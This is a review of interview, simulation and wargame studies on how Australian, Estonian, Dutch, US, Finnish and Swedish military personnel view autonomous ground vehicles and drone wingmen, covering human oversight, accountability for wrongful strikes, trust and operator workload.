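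Schipper's thesis concentrates on oversight and adds little on the benefits of autonomy. It takes the usual ones from earlier literature: greater precision, less risk to soldiers and better efficiency.

### Doubts from experience and doubts from imagination

Much of the Australians' scepticism came from equipment they already had. The army had bought a digital battle management system, which shows commanders where their units are. Major General Findlay said that a picture updated every half hour is of little use when an aircraft can cross a unit's area in a few minutes. An artillery officer claimed that no officer above captain would use the system, because they lacked the training. Another officer recalled a large exercise in 2017 at which the brigade commander was committed to the system, but his staff kept working in the traditional way and, without his noticing, used the system to prepare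 what amounted to slides for him.

These accounts are probably the best evidence in the Australian study, because they describe things that happened and give a specific reason to doubt that a commander's enthusiasm predicts what the staff will do. They do not show that an autonomous system would fail similarly, since many of the problems came from poor radio links, separate purchasing projects and hurried training. But an army that buys autonomous systems in the same way may well have the same problems.

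One officer worried that AI would "take people away from interesting tasks", which in an infantry army means combat. Officers also worried that engineers would automate whatever was easy and leave soldiers the rest. Several doubted that the machines would hold up under enemy pressure, or that an officer would notice if an enemy had tampered with the software.

The Estonians were most worried about identifying targets, particularly in towns. Fighters can mix with civilians, and interviewees thought camouflage paint would defeat facial recognition. Pekarev reports that nearly all of them doubted AI could make these distinctions reliably. Leaving "autonomy" undefined is a problem here, because the point about face paint only applies to a machine that looks for faces. A weapon that looks for tanks has different weaknesses, and it is unclear from these interviews whether the same people would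 have trusted it more.

Estonian officers also feared losing track of the situation when crewed and uncrewed units fought in the same area. Some expected each side to build systems mainly to deceive the other side's systems, because they thought a computer can predict another computer more easily than it can predict a person. If they are right, a machine that performed well in trials could become unreliable once a capable enemy had studied it.

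Officers in both countries raised moral objections, but less often than one might expect. A few Australians objected to more autonomy in targeting, and one feared a descent into "immoral warfare". In Estonia, military ethics was not a central concern, though Pekarev suggests that the questions may have failed to draw it out. Officers answered 21 questions in about an hour, or roughly three minutes each, which left little time to think through an unfamiliar moral problem.

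### Tool or subordinate

The Australian Army's official vision is for autonomous systems to eventually become members of the team rather than tools. Most of the officers who discussed the idea described a more limited role for the machines. They preferred to talk about "optimisation" instead of "replacement", and one described the human staying in charge while the machines do "the bidding".

Neads and colleagues explain this reluctance partly by how soldiers come to trust each other. Soldiers trust comrades for their competence, honesty and loyalty, and expect to be loyal in return. A machine cannot return loyalty, so people judge it by whether it is reliable, predictable and useful. They also tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. For example, a commander may still trust a lieutenant who gets lost once, but stop using a vehicle that makes the same mistake.

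The Estonians reached a similar position for different reasons. They saw war as a struggle of human wills, so a machine, which has no will, could support the fight but not change what war is. It would need only orders, not the leadership that soldiers need. Its lack of fear and feeling would make it easy to command, but was also a reason not to regard it as a subordinate.

This affects whether mission command can extend to machines. Australian doctrine treats mission command as the foundation for working with autonomous systems, but several officers doubted that it still worked between people. One said that in practice it went "hand-in-hand" with micromanagement. Radio and live video now let a general follow a single platoon, and some officers thought that an army so fond of small-unit tactics found this hard to resist. Others believed that mission command still worked well.

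Many of the officers understood mission command as a matter of degree. The more a commander trusts a subordinate's competence and understanding, the less closely she supervises him. By that standard, a commander might give a vehicle some freedom in choosing its route after it has driven the same track safely 200 times, but that record would not justify letting it judge when an order has lost its purpose.

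The Estonian interviewees drew a comparable distinction. They thought a robot might secure a position well, but that deciding the minimum force needed depends on circumstances that can't be reduced to simple rules. They considered it very hard, perhaps impossible, to train a machine in military ethics and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force. Neither group wanted to give a machine as much latitude in using force as a junior officer has. One Australian lieutenant colonel said that commanders dislike a decision process that "is not theirs", and dislike it more when a machine makes the decisions.

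Autonomous systems could still change how much officers delegate to each other. If software lets a company analyse its own drone footage, its commander depends less on brigade headquarters, which may be more willing to let her act independently. If the same software sends a clearer picture upwards, brigade officers can interfere more easily. Neads and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. They add that constant radio traffic reveals a headquarters to the enemy, which may force senior officers to intervene less.

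### At what rank authority should sit

These studies found no agreed rank for commanding autonomous functions. The Australian Defence Force has a concept called "agile control", in which the commander sets the direction, and control of a particular fight passes to whichever unit or system is best placed to manage it. The officers had seen authority move in the opposite direction. One complained that the army had given decisions to the people "with the least situational awareness", so that any change to the plan threw command into confusion.

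In Estonia the answer was "the commander", which could refer to different ranks, because the sample ran from second lieutenant to lieutenant general and officers at both ends of it can command something. If an armed UGV supported a platoon within a brigade, a lieutenant might say "the commander" and mean himself, because he can see the street, while a general might mean the brigade commander, because an error could have political consequences. To discover such a disagreement, an interviewer would have to describe one strike and ask each officer to name the lowest rank that should be able to approve it.

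Schipper's thesis examines the legal side of authority in the targeting cycle, in which a force chooses a target, checks it, attacks it and assesses the result. Each step that involves a legal judgement needs someone who can make it. Schipper concludes that autonomous weapons cannot reliably meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict, so delegating those steps to a weapon leaves no one who can reliably make the judgement, whatever the rank of the officer who delegated them.

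### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The Estonian interviewees placed responsibility only on the commander who gives the order, which excludes the engineer, the manufacturer and the state. Elsewhere in the dissertation, however, Pekarev describes an understanding within the Estonian forces that the weapon's human operator remains accountable.

The answer "the commander" does not settle who is responsible, because the person who gives the order and the person who switches on the weapon may be different people. A company commander could order a sergeant to send an armed vehicle into a village that her scouts have reported empty. An hour later, the sergeant switches on the weapon, although his screen now shows people in the street. Existing military law can hold the commander to account for giving the order and the sergeant for switching on the weapon despite having newer information. The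 Estonian officers might well have agreed if someone had described the case to them.

Pekarev also used software to measure how often words occurred together in the transcripts. The correlation was 0.67 between "commander" and "command" and 0.21 between "responsible" and "command". With only 18 transcripts, a correlation of 0.21 could easily arise by chance. Even a high correlation would not show what people thought, since they would use both words whether they were saying that command carries responsibility or denying it. The finding therefore depends on Pekarev's interpretation of what people said.

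Pekarev also wanted to know whether ordinary Estonians would disagree with military professionals. In spring 2021 a polling company held six online focus groups with 53 citizens, who watched a short film of an armed ground vehicle attacking an armoured one. Much like the officers, they held responsible the person in the military who orders the use of the weapon. One explanation is that this view is a common moral intuition that owes little to military service. Another is that Pekarev analysed both sets of transcripts using themes from the same literature review, which would make similar answers easier to find.

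One Australian officer feared that officers would hesitate to overrule a computer because they might later have to prove in court that their own judgement had been better. They would remain legally responsible for the attack but lose some of their freedom to decide on it. Holding only the commander responsible could increase the pressure to follow the machine's advice, since that choice may seem easier to defend in court. As a possible remedy, Neads and colleagues mention software that gives officers information without recommending a course of action.

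They also cite a case in which a system's design contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft. Inquiries found technical faults in the equipment for telling friend from foe, but also criticised a design and a doctrine that gave automatic processes priority over the operators' decisions. Blaming only the operator, or only the officer who ordered the battery into position, would not have addressed the problems with the design and doctrine.

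Schipper uses the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, published by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and colleagues in 2021, which is meant to cover all these contributions. It divides oversight into a governance layer of rules and institutions, a sociotechnical layer of people working with the machine, and a technical layer for the machine itself. Each layer has to function before, during and after deployment. The table gives example questions for the nine combinations, applied to an imaginary armed vehicle that selects its own targets. The questions do not come from the thesis.

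| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who checks that the weapon is lawful? | Who may order its use, and where? | Who investigates a wrongful strike? |
| Sociotechnical | Has the crew practised stopping it? | Can the operator understand what it is about to do? | Can the operator explain why nobody stopped it? |
| Technical | Did the tests include streets with civilians? | Does the software keep to its limits? | Do the records show what it detected? |

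Schipper found that the law of armed conflict and clear lines of responsibility were deeply rooted in the Dutch army's culture, but that autonomous weapons exposed weaknesses before, during and after deployment. Before deployment, it is hard to review thoroughly whether a new weapon is lawful, as Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. During deployment, the problem is delegating legal judgements in the targeting cycle. Afterwards, accountability weakens when the army reviews what happened.

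The first finding is plausible because, as Neads and colleagues explain, a machine-learning system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Reviewers can test such a weapon in 500 situations and still not know what it will do in the next one.

The framework helped Schipper find the gaps but not close them, so Schipper added a second one, Glassbox, which turns a norm into behaviour that inspectors can observe and audit. An army could, for instance, translate "protect schools" into a ban on firing within 300 metres of any school on the map, and then check the vehicle's records. Glassbox works less well for proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage changes with every attack, so a fixed distance cannot capture the comparison. Schipper concludes that both frameworks are useful but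 that the army would also need continuous testing, better control of its data and close work with industry.

The Dutch findings are more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as evidence of what officers think. Schipper began with a framework that has nine places to look for gaps, so the study was likely to find some. The test consisted of interviews and documents, and nobody used the framework to supervise a weapon, so it is unknown whether a busy headquarters could answer all nine questions in time.

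### Rank, branch or country

The studies have similar findings on the use of force. Australians and Estonians wanted people to keep the decision to kill, and Schipper's conclusion that autonomous weapons cannot reliably meet the legal requirements supports their view. The studies differ mostly on how useful the machines will be and who is keen to have them.

Senior officers in Estonia were especially sceptical, while Estonians who had worked with the vehicles were more optimistic. The people with experience were probably more junior on the whole, because operator courses seldom include generals, so the scepticism could come from seniority or from lack of practice. The optimism could also have come before the experience, if people who already liked robots volunteered for the courses.

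In Australia, interviewees complained that senior officers were too enthusiastic, falling for "silver bullets" and forcing digital systems on a doubtful army. Most of these critics were lieutenant colonels talking about their superiors, so their accounts are weak evidence of what generals believe. Still, they count somewhat against the idea that high rank by itself makes officers sceptical. Whether an officer has sponsored a project or has had to make it work may matter more than rank.

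The Australian study gives some support to the idea that officers' views depend on their post. Officers serving with regiments were quick to suspect that the army wanted automation to cut jobs. Staff at army headquarters also linked automation to job cuts, but saw the savings as a way to make adoption possible as well as a motive for it. The effect of branch is harder to judge. The artillery had used digital fire control for years, yet an artillery officer said that nobody above captain would touch the battle management system. Engineering, intelligence, signals and aviation had only one identified officer each, so any differences between these branches could be differences between individuals.

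National circumstances probably explain part of the disagreement about labour. The Australian Army is a professional force that struggles to sustain more than one brigade abroad, so its officers look for ways to do more with a brigade. Estonia relies heavily on reservists, who have little time to learn complicated equipment and may find it has changed before their next exercise. Australian officers also expected the coming decade to bring mainly economic pressure, subversion and cyber attacks, and one saw no preparation for a physical threat to Australia. The Estonian officers had a conventional war in mind and preferred conventional weapons for it.

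However, the studies differed in topic and date as well as country. The Australians discussed teaming in general in 2020, the Estonians discussed ground vehicles and autonomous weapons in 2021, and Schipper's thesis on lethal weapons appeared after three years of drone warfare in Ukraine. To isolate the effect of national practice, researchers would have to give similar officers in each army the same description and ask them the same questions at about the same time.

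### What 11 or 18 interviews can support

How likely a small sample is to reveal a view depends on how many officers hold it. Suppose that a share *p* of all officers hold some view, and that researchers pick *n* officers at random from a large army. Each officer has a chance of 1 − *p* of not holding the view, so the chance of meeting it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of officers hold a view, the chance that at least one of 18 randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. With 11 interviewees, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent.

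| Share of officers who hold the view | Chance of hearing it in 18 interviews | Chance of hearing it in 11 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 43% |
| 10% | 85% | 69% |
| 20% | 98% | 91% |

The calculation assumes that everyone who holds the view mentions it. If only half of them do, a view held by 10 per cent is as hard to find as one held by 5 per cent, and the chance of hearing it in 18 interviews drops from 85 to 60 per cent. Officers may well keep quiet about an opinion that could harm their careers, especially when colleagues interview them, as in Estonia.

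None of the three samples was random, so the percentages do not strictly apply to them. Choosing people from many different posts, as Neads and colleagues did, can uncover a wider range of views than a random sample of the same size, but it does not help find views concentrated among people left out of the sample. No Australian captain, lieutenant or sergeant took part, although they would be the ones working beside the machines.

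The interviews also provide little evidence of how common a view is. Neads and colleagues write that "some participants" pointed to the danger of deferring to machines, including the fear of having to justify an override in court, but their endnote lists only one interview, with a cavalry officer. Elsewhere they report that "many Australian officers" see tension over mission command, and list two interviews. The notes may not include everyone who agreed, but the evidence falls well short of showing that most of the officer corps holds this view.

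If those 17 officers had been a random sample and exactly one had mentioned a fear of ending up in court, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all officers who would mention it would run from about 0.1 to 29 per cent. Similarly, if the 18 Estonian interviewees had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, 15 per cent of the forces could still disagree, at the same level of confidence.

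For some purposes, it hardly matters how many officers share a view. An engineer who learns that an officer might follow a machine's bad advice to protect himself in court can add a button for recording why he overruled it. That may be worth doing even if the fear is rare. But an army that wants to know how many of its officers would refuse to use the machine has to question far more officers.

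## Interviews with pilots and vehicle crews

The army officers in Australia, Estonia and the Netherlands spoke mostly about machines that somebody else would operate. A fighter pilot with drone wingmen would have to direct them while flying, and a lieutenant with robotic combat vehicles would direct them from inside another vehicle, on the move and possibly under fire. Both have a reason to delegate regardless of how good the software is, because they cannot watch everything at once.

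Ernst et al. expect that planning and managing tasks for the drones that escort their aircraft will become a main function of fighter crews, and that ordinary piloting will matter less. The drones would take on the high-risk tasks, and the crew would enter a dangerous area only if there were no other option. The US armed forces call such drones collaborative combat aircraft.

### Pilots as parents

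Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves in a parental role while the machine was still developing. During this period they would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. They would probably lose that trust if it acted unethically once they felt it had matured.

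If a drone marked an ambulance as a target during its first month with a squadron, the pilot supervising it might conclude that it needed more training on ambulances, and correct it. If it made the same mistake after two years of reliable performance, the pilot could no longer blame a lack of training and would have to wonder what else the squadron had misjudged about the machine. This attitude is more forgiving than the one Neads and colleagues described in Australia, where people excuse a machine's mistakes less readily than a comrade's. The pilots may have been more patient because they imagined themselves teaching a machine that could learn.

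The comparison with a child fits software badly in some respects. Children mature gradually, but an update can change a drone's behaviour overnight. A pilot who has spent a year learning to trust one version has no good reason to treat the next version as equally mature, even though the airframe is the same. Maturity in these interviews is also the pilot's subjective impression, so two pilots in one squadron could hold the same drone to different standards on the same day.

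Before trusting a mature machine again after an unethical act, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation, but they doubted that they could. They also expected the machine to indicate that it was improving or planned to. An apology alone would probably not be enough. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports on focus groups with people who had worked with a simulated teammate that committed ethical violations. They said that neither its apologies nor its denials repaired the damage to their trust, but they would still trust it to perform tasks. Similarly, a pilot might keep using a drone for reconnaissance after losing faith in its judgement about people.

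Lopez and colleagues point out a tension in how the pilots picture the machine. At first the pilot is responsible because the machine is too childlike to be held morally responsible. The pilot remains responsible as the machine becomes more advanced, but its reasoning may then be too complex for anyone to follow or check.

As with the army samples, 14 interviews cannot show how many pilots share this picture.

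### Managing without steering

In *The Next Generation Cockpit*, Weigand and Embacher (2024) asked fighter pilots what they wanted from future cockpits, including ones from which they would direct uncrewed aircraft. The researchers coded the transcripts and identified the main categories by how often the codes occurred. The abstract does not give the number of pilots or their air force, so the results cannot be taken to represent any particular country's pilots.

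The pilots welcomed uncrewed aircraft as a way to add combat power, gather more information and keep people out of dangerous airspace. Their main worry was workload. One warned against "creating more task load for the single remaining pilot up there" and against having the crew spend its time on tiny adjustments. They wanted to manage the drones without controlling every movement, but insisted on making critical decisions themselves because they considered people more creative at it. They were almost evenly split on how the drones should communicate with them, but wanted some kind of feedback either way.

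The pilots agreed more about adaptive automation, which takes on more or fewer of the tasks in the pilot's own cockpit as the situation changes. All of them wanted to be able to override it. They were happy to hand over tasks, but they wanted to see what the automation was doing and why, and to be able to predict what it would do. One pilot said it would be "great" if the aircraft announced a change from one state to another, but bad if it "wildly switches around". If the radar mode changed without notice, for example, a pilot might take an empty screen to mean that there were no other aircraft around.

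The pilots accepted that emergencies, high workload, the phase of flight and outside conditions such as bright sun could trigger a change. Almost all of them criticized using measurements of the pilot's body as a trigger. One feared that a display that rearranged itself in response to such measurements would destroy the pilot's grasp of the situation "in a second".

This objection creates a practical difficulty, because automation that helps busy pilots has to detect when they are busy. Developers could instead estimate workload from a pilot's current tasks, but a pilot with many tasks does not always want help. *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* reports trials of one such adaptive approach. Pilots rated it well in realistic settings, but it gave them no useful assistance when they wanted to concentrate on a single task.

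Some pilots thought that reliability would lead to trust. Others said trust was irrelevant, because their lives depended on the system and they would have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire that measured trust by how often pilots use a system would count this second group as trusting it. All the pilots agreed that the system must at least work as intended, which past fighters had often failed to do.

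### Two majors and six vehicles

The US Army's Next Generation Combat Vehicle concept addresses operators' limited attention by adding more operators. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, studied a version in which a section has two robotic vehicles and one crewed vehicle carrying seven soldiers. Two soldiers operate the crewed vehicle, two operate each robot, and the seventh may command the section. Two sections make a platoon of 14 soldiers and six vehicles.

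No experienced robotic combat vehicle crews existed, so Huang and colleagues worked from Army manuals and interviewed two Army majors, one for two hours and the other for one hour. One had led platoons of tanks and scout vehicles, and the other had led mechanised infantry and taught at an infantry school. Neither had driven a robotic combat vehicle or fired its weapons, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they learned less about the driver's and gunner's points of view than about the platoon leader's.

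The researchers focused on movement to contact, in which a platoon advances to find an enemy whose position is unclear. When the platoon makes contact, its leader can attack, defend, bypass, delay or withdraw. The table summarizes the work each role would do under the concept. It comes mostly from Army literature, which military experts checked in separate sessions, so it describes what the job requires more than what crews expect.

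| Role | What they need to see | What they need to say | What they need to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair operating a robot | Its position relative to friends, enemies, obstacles and its assigned sector of fire | That it has reached its place, is about to make an unexpected move, or has found or hit an enemy | How to carry out a move, and how to engage a target once they have any approval they need |
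| Section leader | The ground outside and how all three vehicles are doing | Tasks for the crews, and reports on ammunition, casualties and equipment | Who moves when, and whether a robot may fire if the rules require approval |
| Platoon leader | The whole platoon and the forces around it | Plans and targets to neighbouring units, reports to the company commander | Formations, changes of plan and when to shift fire |

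The majors' experience suggests that a leader might take in little of this from a screen. Their vehicles had a digital map showing friendly units, but they generally avoided using it during operations because the icons were hard to read, the positions updated slowly, and entering anything precisely was difficult in a vehicle bouncing over rough ground. They used a satellite navigation device, a printed map and the radio instead. Alarms, such as maintenance warnings, distracted them at the busiest moments. They wanted future systems to keep information available without forcing it on them.

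A robot's operators would not have that choice, because the display is their only view of the road. They would also be steering one vehicle while sitting in another, and Huang and colleagues warn that the mismatch between what they see and feel could cause motion sickness and navigation errors. The majors could open a hatch. One said that if the platoon leader had to sit in the back of a sealed vehicle, he or she should still have some way to look out in case the cameras failed.

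Radio communication also limits a leader's attention. One of the majors cited a rule of thumb that a commander should deal directly with no more than four people, including superiors and peers. In the robotic platoon, the leader would already have five contacts: one for each of three vehicles in one section, one for the second section and one for the company commander. Platoon leaders today follow three or four radio networks at once. One major set each network to a different volume and sent two of them to separate ears. The other kept the volume equal and relied on call signs. When the networks were too crowded for an urgent message, someone would say "Break, break, break" and everyone else would stop talking.

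Both majors preferred to explain the commander's intent and let subordinates decide how to act. They expected a good team that had lost its radio link to know what to do next from its plans and drills. One added that a well-functioning team often talks less, because its members know one another's habits. A commander who takes an experienced gunner's silence as a sign that all is well could be misled by silence from a robot's operators, who may be struggling with a frozen screen.

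A leader who sees a robot leave its planned route may also be unable to tell whether its operator or its software turned it. Huang and colleagues raise this case without resolving it. If the operator turned the robot, the leader can call and ask why. But if the software did, the operator may be just as surprised, and the call may distract the one person who could correct it. If the leader is looking at the map, a small light on it could show whether the operator or the software is driving, without adding to the radio traffic.

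The same problem arises when a machine supplies bad information. One major said that if part of what a computer showed him was confusing or wrong, he would turn off or ignore the whole source. That saves effort but may discard a good sensor along with a bad one. Experienced fighter pilots may be more discriminating. PsyPost describes an experiment by researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors in which these pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones instead of losing trust in the whole group.

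In 2020, Huang and colleagues expected target engagement to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future because automated decisions were not yet perfectly reliable. This argument weakens as the software improves, unlike the Estonian officers' view that the minimum force needed cannot be reduced to rules.

### Agreeing on roles in advance

Leaders who want to avoid supervising constantly can divide the work before they get busy. A 2019 experiment with 24 participants tested two ways of doing this. Each participant worked with a human or software teammate to manage several simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a base. In some trials, the participant supervised the teammate and directed how tasks were divided. In others, the two worked as a team with separate roles. Each participant completed four half-hour trials, trying both arrangements in simpler and more complex missions.

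Teams performed better on every measure and had a lower workload when their members had separate roles. Teams with a software partner did as well as all-human teams, but with only 24 people split between the two kinds of team, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People communicated more with human partners and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable. The participants did not have to fly an aircraft themselves, and the experiment measured their performance, not what aircrew want. The results give some support to the pilots' preference for managing over steering, but a fighter pilot who agrees on separate roles with a drone may be too busy to notice when the drone fails in its role.

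Roles agreed in advance can also stop fitting the situation, particularly after a jammed link has made them impossible to change. Researchers in Sweden studied what a drone would then need to know about the pilot's intent. They interviewed four experienced fighter pilots, a ground-station operator and two specialists in uncrewed aircraft for an hour each. Each interviewee played the pilot in a reconnaissance mission while the interviewer moved the story along, using drawings and objects on large sheets of paper. At one point someone had to transfer control of a drone, and at another the link failed.

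The researchers sorted the answers into levels, from how the pilot understands the situation, through goals, priorities and plans, down to the timing of actions and the physical equipment. An imaginary mission shows why these levels matter. A pilot sends a drone to photograph a bridge, and the link fails just as an enemy radar switches on. If the drone's software stores only the route, the drone flies on to the bridge. If it also stores the pilot's preference for staying undetected over getting the picture, the drone can turn back. Seven interviews can show which priorities pilots mention in such a scenario, but not whether software could infer them in flight from the pilot's actions.

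### Predictable wingmen or surprising ones

Aircrew have begun to comment publicly on drone wingmen. Two of them, both American and each speaking only for himself, disagree about how predictable a drone should be to the pilot flying with it.

Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a Navy F/A-18 pilot and tactics instructor, told the defence news site TWZ in 2025 that he trusts a human wingman because they have had the same training (*Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*). He knows that the other pilot will behave consistently and can explain any odd decision in a debrief, and he wants the same from a drone. Pilots would have to prepare partly in simulation, since the drones might fly dozens or even hundreds of miles away, out of sight. But he thinks pilots also need to fly with real drones, just as they fire real missiles in training. At the time, the Navy had not decided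 which drone it wanted.

Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate the YFQ-42A, a collaborative combat aircraft, and in autumn 2025 he stood by to take over from its software during test flights. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) compares his role to a dog handler's. He had the most difficulty with behaviour that was "both correct and unexpected". A test pilot's instinct is to stop a machine that does something strange, but the Air Force is buying this software partly because it can find solutions the operator did not think of. Search argues that if pilots reject everything they do not understand, the Air Force might as well buy ordinary remote-controlled drones.

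In his simple example from the tests, the software was on its first live flight in one of these aircraft. It had to hold an altitude and speed inside an area on the map and decide for itself which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a heading the team had planned, to reduce the risk of a collision. An expert was on call throughout, but combat pilots will not have one.

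Search wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. The manual would use measured probabilities to rate how difficult each task is for the software, because human intuition is a poor guide. For instance, losing one corner of a patrol area causes a human pilot little difficulty, but the software may start cutting across the area to cover more ground. Search also notes that a bug in the latest update could undo any amount of good training, so the ratings would need regular checking.

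The weakness of Search's proposal is that judging a surprise takes time. A pilot who stops every unexpected turn only has to notice it, while a pilot who follows Search's advice has to work out whether the turn makes sense, perhaps in the middle of a dogfight. With Jbeily's predictable drone, the pilot would have less to work out at that moment, but the drone might miss a good move. An air force could use both approaches, giving the software more freedom when a drone is searching far away than when it is near other friendly aircraft. The pilot would still need to know which rule applied at any given time.

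### What happens while the pilot is busy

Search treats the operator's attention as one of the conditions under which the software has to work. He says a person can fly one drone at a time when landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds when the drones are patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send a drone one command every five minutes. Search would therefore rate a task as harder for the software when it needs more commands than the operator has time to give.

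Some invented numbers show how quickly that can happen. Suppose each drone needs a decision from the pilot three times an hour on average, at random moments, and the pilot can answer one request every five minutes. With *n* drones, the average number of requests in a five-minute gap is *m* = *n*/4, and the chance that two or more arrive in the same gap is:

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*)

| Drones | Requests per hour | Chance of two or more requests in one gap |
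|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 6 | 9% |
| 4 | 12 | 26% |
| 8 | 24 | 59% |

The pilot can answer 12 requests an hour. Four drones would send that many, leaving no time to clear a backlog, and eight would send twice as many. Even a single request would wait two and a half minutes on average, and a drone flying at 900 km/h covers nearly 40 km in that time. The pilot can cope with more drones only by letting them make more decisions without asking.

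That choice affects what the pilot can fairly be held responsible for. A pilot who could not watch a drone can hardly be blamed for failing to stop it, but may be at fault for accepting four drones when there was time to watch only two, or for giving them too wide an area. If a squadron commander assigned the four drones over the pilot's objection, the commander bears much of that responsibility. The pilots whom Lopez and colleagues interviewed would feel responsible for a developing machine's behaviour, but that feeling does not show that they could have prevented the act. Search calls for guidance on what operators are responsible for as conditions change, and warns that without it they will have no reason to trust these systems or take responsibility for them.

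In the robotic platoon, two soldiers watch each robot, so the gap in attention is more likely to occur one level up, with the section leader. A gunner may identify a target and ask for permission to fire while the section leader is talking to the company commander. If the gunner must hold fire until the leader answers, the robot may be lost, though it carries no crew. If the gunner may fire after 20 seconds without an answer, the leader's silence counts as consent, and whoever wrote that rule has made part of the decision before the platoon sets out.

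## Simulations and wargames in which soldiers give the orders

In a simulation, an officer who wants to send a robotic vehicle against enemy armour has to write or speak the order, and someone has to carry it out before the enemy arrives. This exposes problems within minutes that she might never mention in an interview, where she can describe the decision without wording the order. For example, it may be unclear which of several vehicles she means. Researchers have had soldiers give such orders on a virtual battlefield in Finland, in a board game in Sweden and in a series of exercises in the United States that ended with live ammunition.

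### The Laykka and its first battles

The Finnish study *Effectiveness of an Expendable Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (Andersson, Halme and colleagues, 2024) describes the Laykka, an experimental UGV meant to be cheap enough to lose. It has four wheels, weighs 100 to 150 kg, is built mainly from commercial parts and is small enough to transport with an ordinary car. A soldier can steer it with a game controller over radio, Wi-Fi or a mobile network, at up to 10 km/h. Interchangeable modules let it scout, fire anti-tank rockets or act as a mine. It can also destroy itself beside a target with the force of about 20 kg of TNT.

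The 2024 experiment tested whether such vehicles could delay an attack. Reserve officer students played mechanised infantry in Virtual Battlespace 3, a program that armed forces in more than 50 countries use for training. Staff officers ran the defence, and one operator controlled two to ten Laykkas. The vehicles stalled a company's main fighting units in three battles out of four, and smaller forces in 11 out of 12.

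Four battles against a company are too few to estimate reliably how often the defence would succeed. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. The simulation also left out electronic warfare, although a remotely driven vehicle depends on its radio link. Christian Andersson, the lead author, developed the Laykka and so has a stake in how well it does.

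### An officer behind the curtain

*Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025) describes a second, much larger experiment, this one about command. Its aim was to find out which autonomous functions the Laykka needs and where people should control it. Andersson, Laine and Okkonen worked with the Finnish Defence Forces and 470 participants, 458 of whom played the soldiers on both sides. Most of these soldiers were conscripts, 26 were officers or other staff, and only 92 had direct contact with the Laykka commands. Five commissioned officers operated the vehicles, and seven observers, either higher-ranking officers or civilian specialists, recorded what happened.

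The 458 participants formed 22 groups of roughly 20 people. In each session, one group defended as a platoon with 16 Laykkas while another attacked as a full mechanised infantry company. The two groups fought four battles and swapped sides after the second. The researchers ran 48 battles in all, four of them without UGVs to show how much stronger the attackers would otherwise be.

No available software could run the vehicles as the researchers intended, so they used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person carries out the instructions given to a machine. Kelley described the method in 1983 as a way to design programs that accept everyday language. It lets researchers see what people ask of a machine before anyone has decided what the machine will accept.

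In a defending group's first battle, the operators worked openly with the platoon, and soldiers could give them orders through a mock screen or by shouting. In the second battle, the operators sat apart and played the part of an AI, and soldiers could reach them only through the screen. The screen had buttons that filled in parts of an order, but soldiers could add to the text or write a new message without the buttons.

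The hidden officers probably understood orders better than a future AI would, but noticed less. An officer understands tactics and can often guess what a hurried conscript meant, which the software on a cheap, disposable vehicle may never do as well. But even if all five operators worked at once, each had about three vehicles to watch, and they found that hard. Software could watch all 16 cameras without tiring. The soldiers' experience is therefore a poor guide to how a real autonomous Laykka would perform.

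Every platoon worked with the human operators first and the simulated AI second, so any improvement in its orders or results could be due to practice. Soldiers who had just been shouting to an officer may also have guessed who was answering them as the AI.

### Comfortable infantry and struggling operators

When the 458 soldiers rated the autonomous Laykka, 26 to 54 per cent of their answers were positive, 41 to 61 per cent neutral and 5 to 17 per cent negative, depending on the question. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the soldiers considered it useful, effective and desirable. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that few soldiers objected to the vehicle and many had no strong view of it. On the question with the fewest positive answers, 26 per cent were positive and at most 17 per cent negative, so at least 57 per cent were neutral. Even on the best-rated question, only a little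 over half were positive.

Four in five of these soldiers did not use the commands directly. The researchers pooled everyone's answers because they hardly differed between soldiers who had used the commands and those who had not. The ratings therefore mostly describe fighting beside an autonomous vehicle rather than commanding one.

The soldiers' comments are more informative than their ratings. They felt safer with a machine ahead of them to meet the enemy first. When they had to withdraw, they found it comforting that a machine was still slowing the attackers down. They also liked being able to send a vehicle for a wounded comrade under fire instead of exposing more people. However, a remote-controlled vehicle could do all of this too, so the comments are better evidence for uncrewed vehicles than for autonomous ones.

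The five operators were less content, and their ratings of the mock interface were spread almost evenly from negative to positive but leaned negative. They had trouble switching between vehicles and watching several at once, found the controls too sensitive, and risked setting off a self-destruct charge close to their own infantry. Several times they chose a vehicle that was far behind the enemy or too far ahead, and had to drive it closer before it could do anything.

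The Finnish operators asked for several screens, or at least several windows, showing what every vehicle was doing, and for a quick way to place waypoints on the map. They also wanted the vehicles to alert them to enemies and recommend which Laykka to send. The two American majors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed had complained that alarms distracted them at the busiest moments. They probably differed because the majors were leading platoons, while a Finnish operator had only the vehicles to look after and could miss an enemy by watching the wrong camera.

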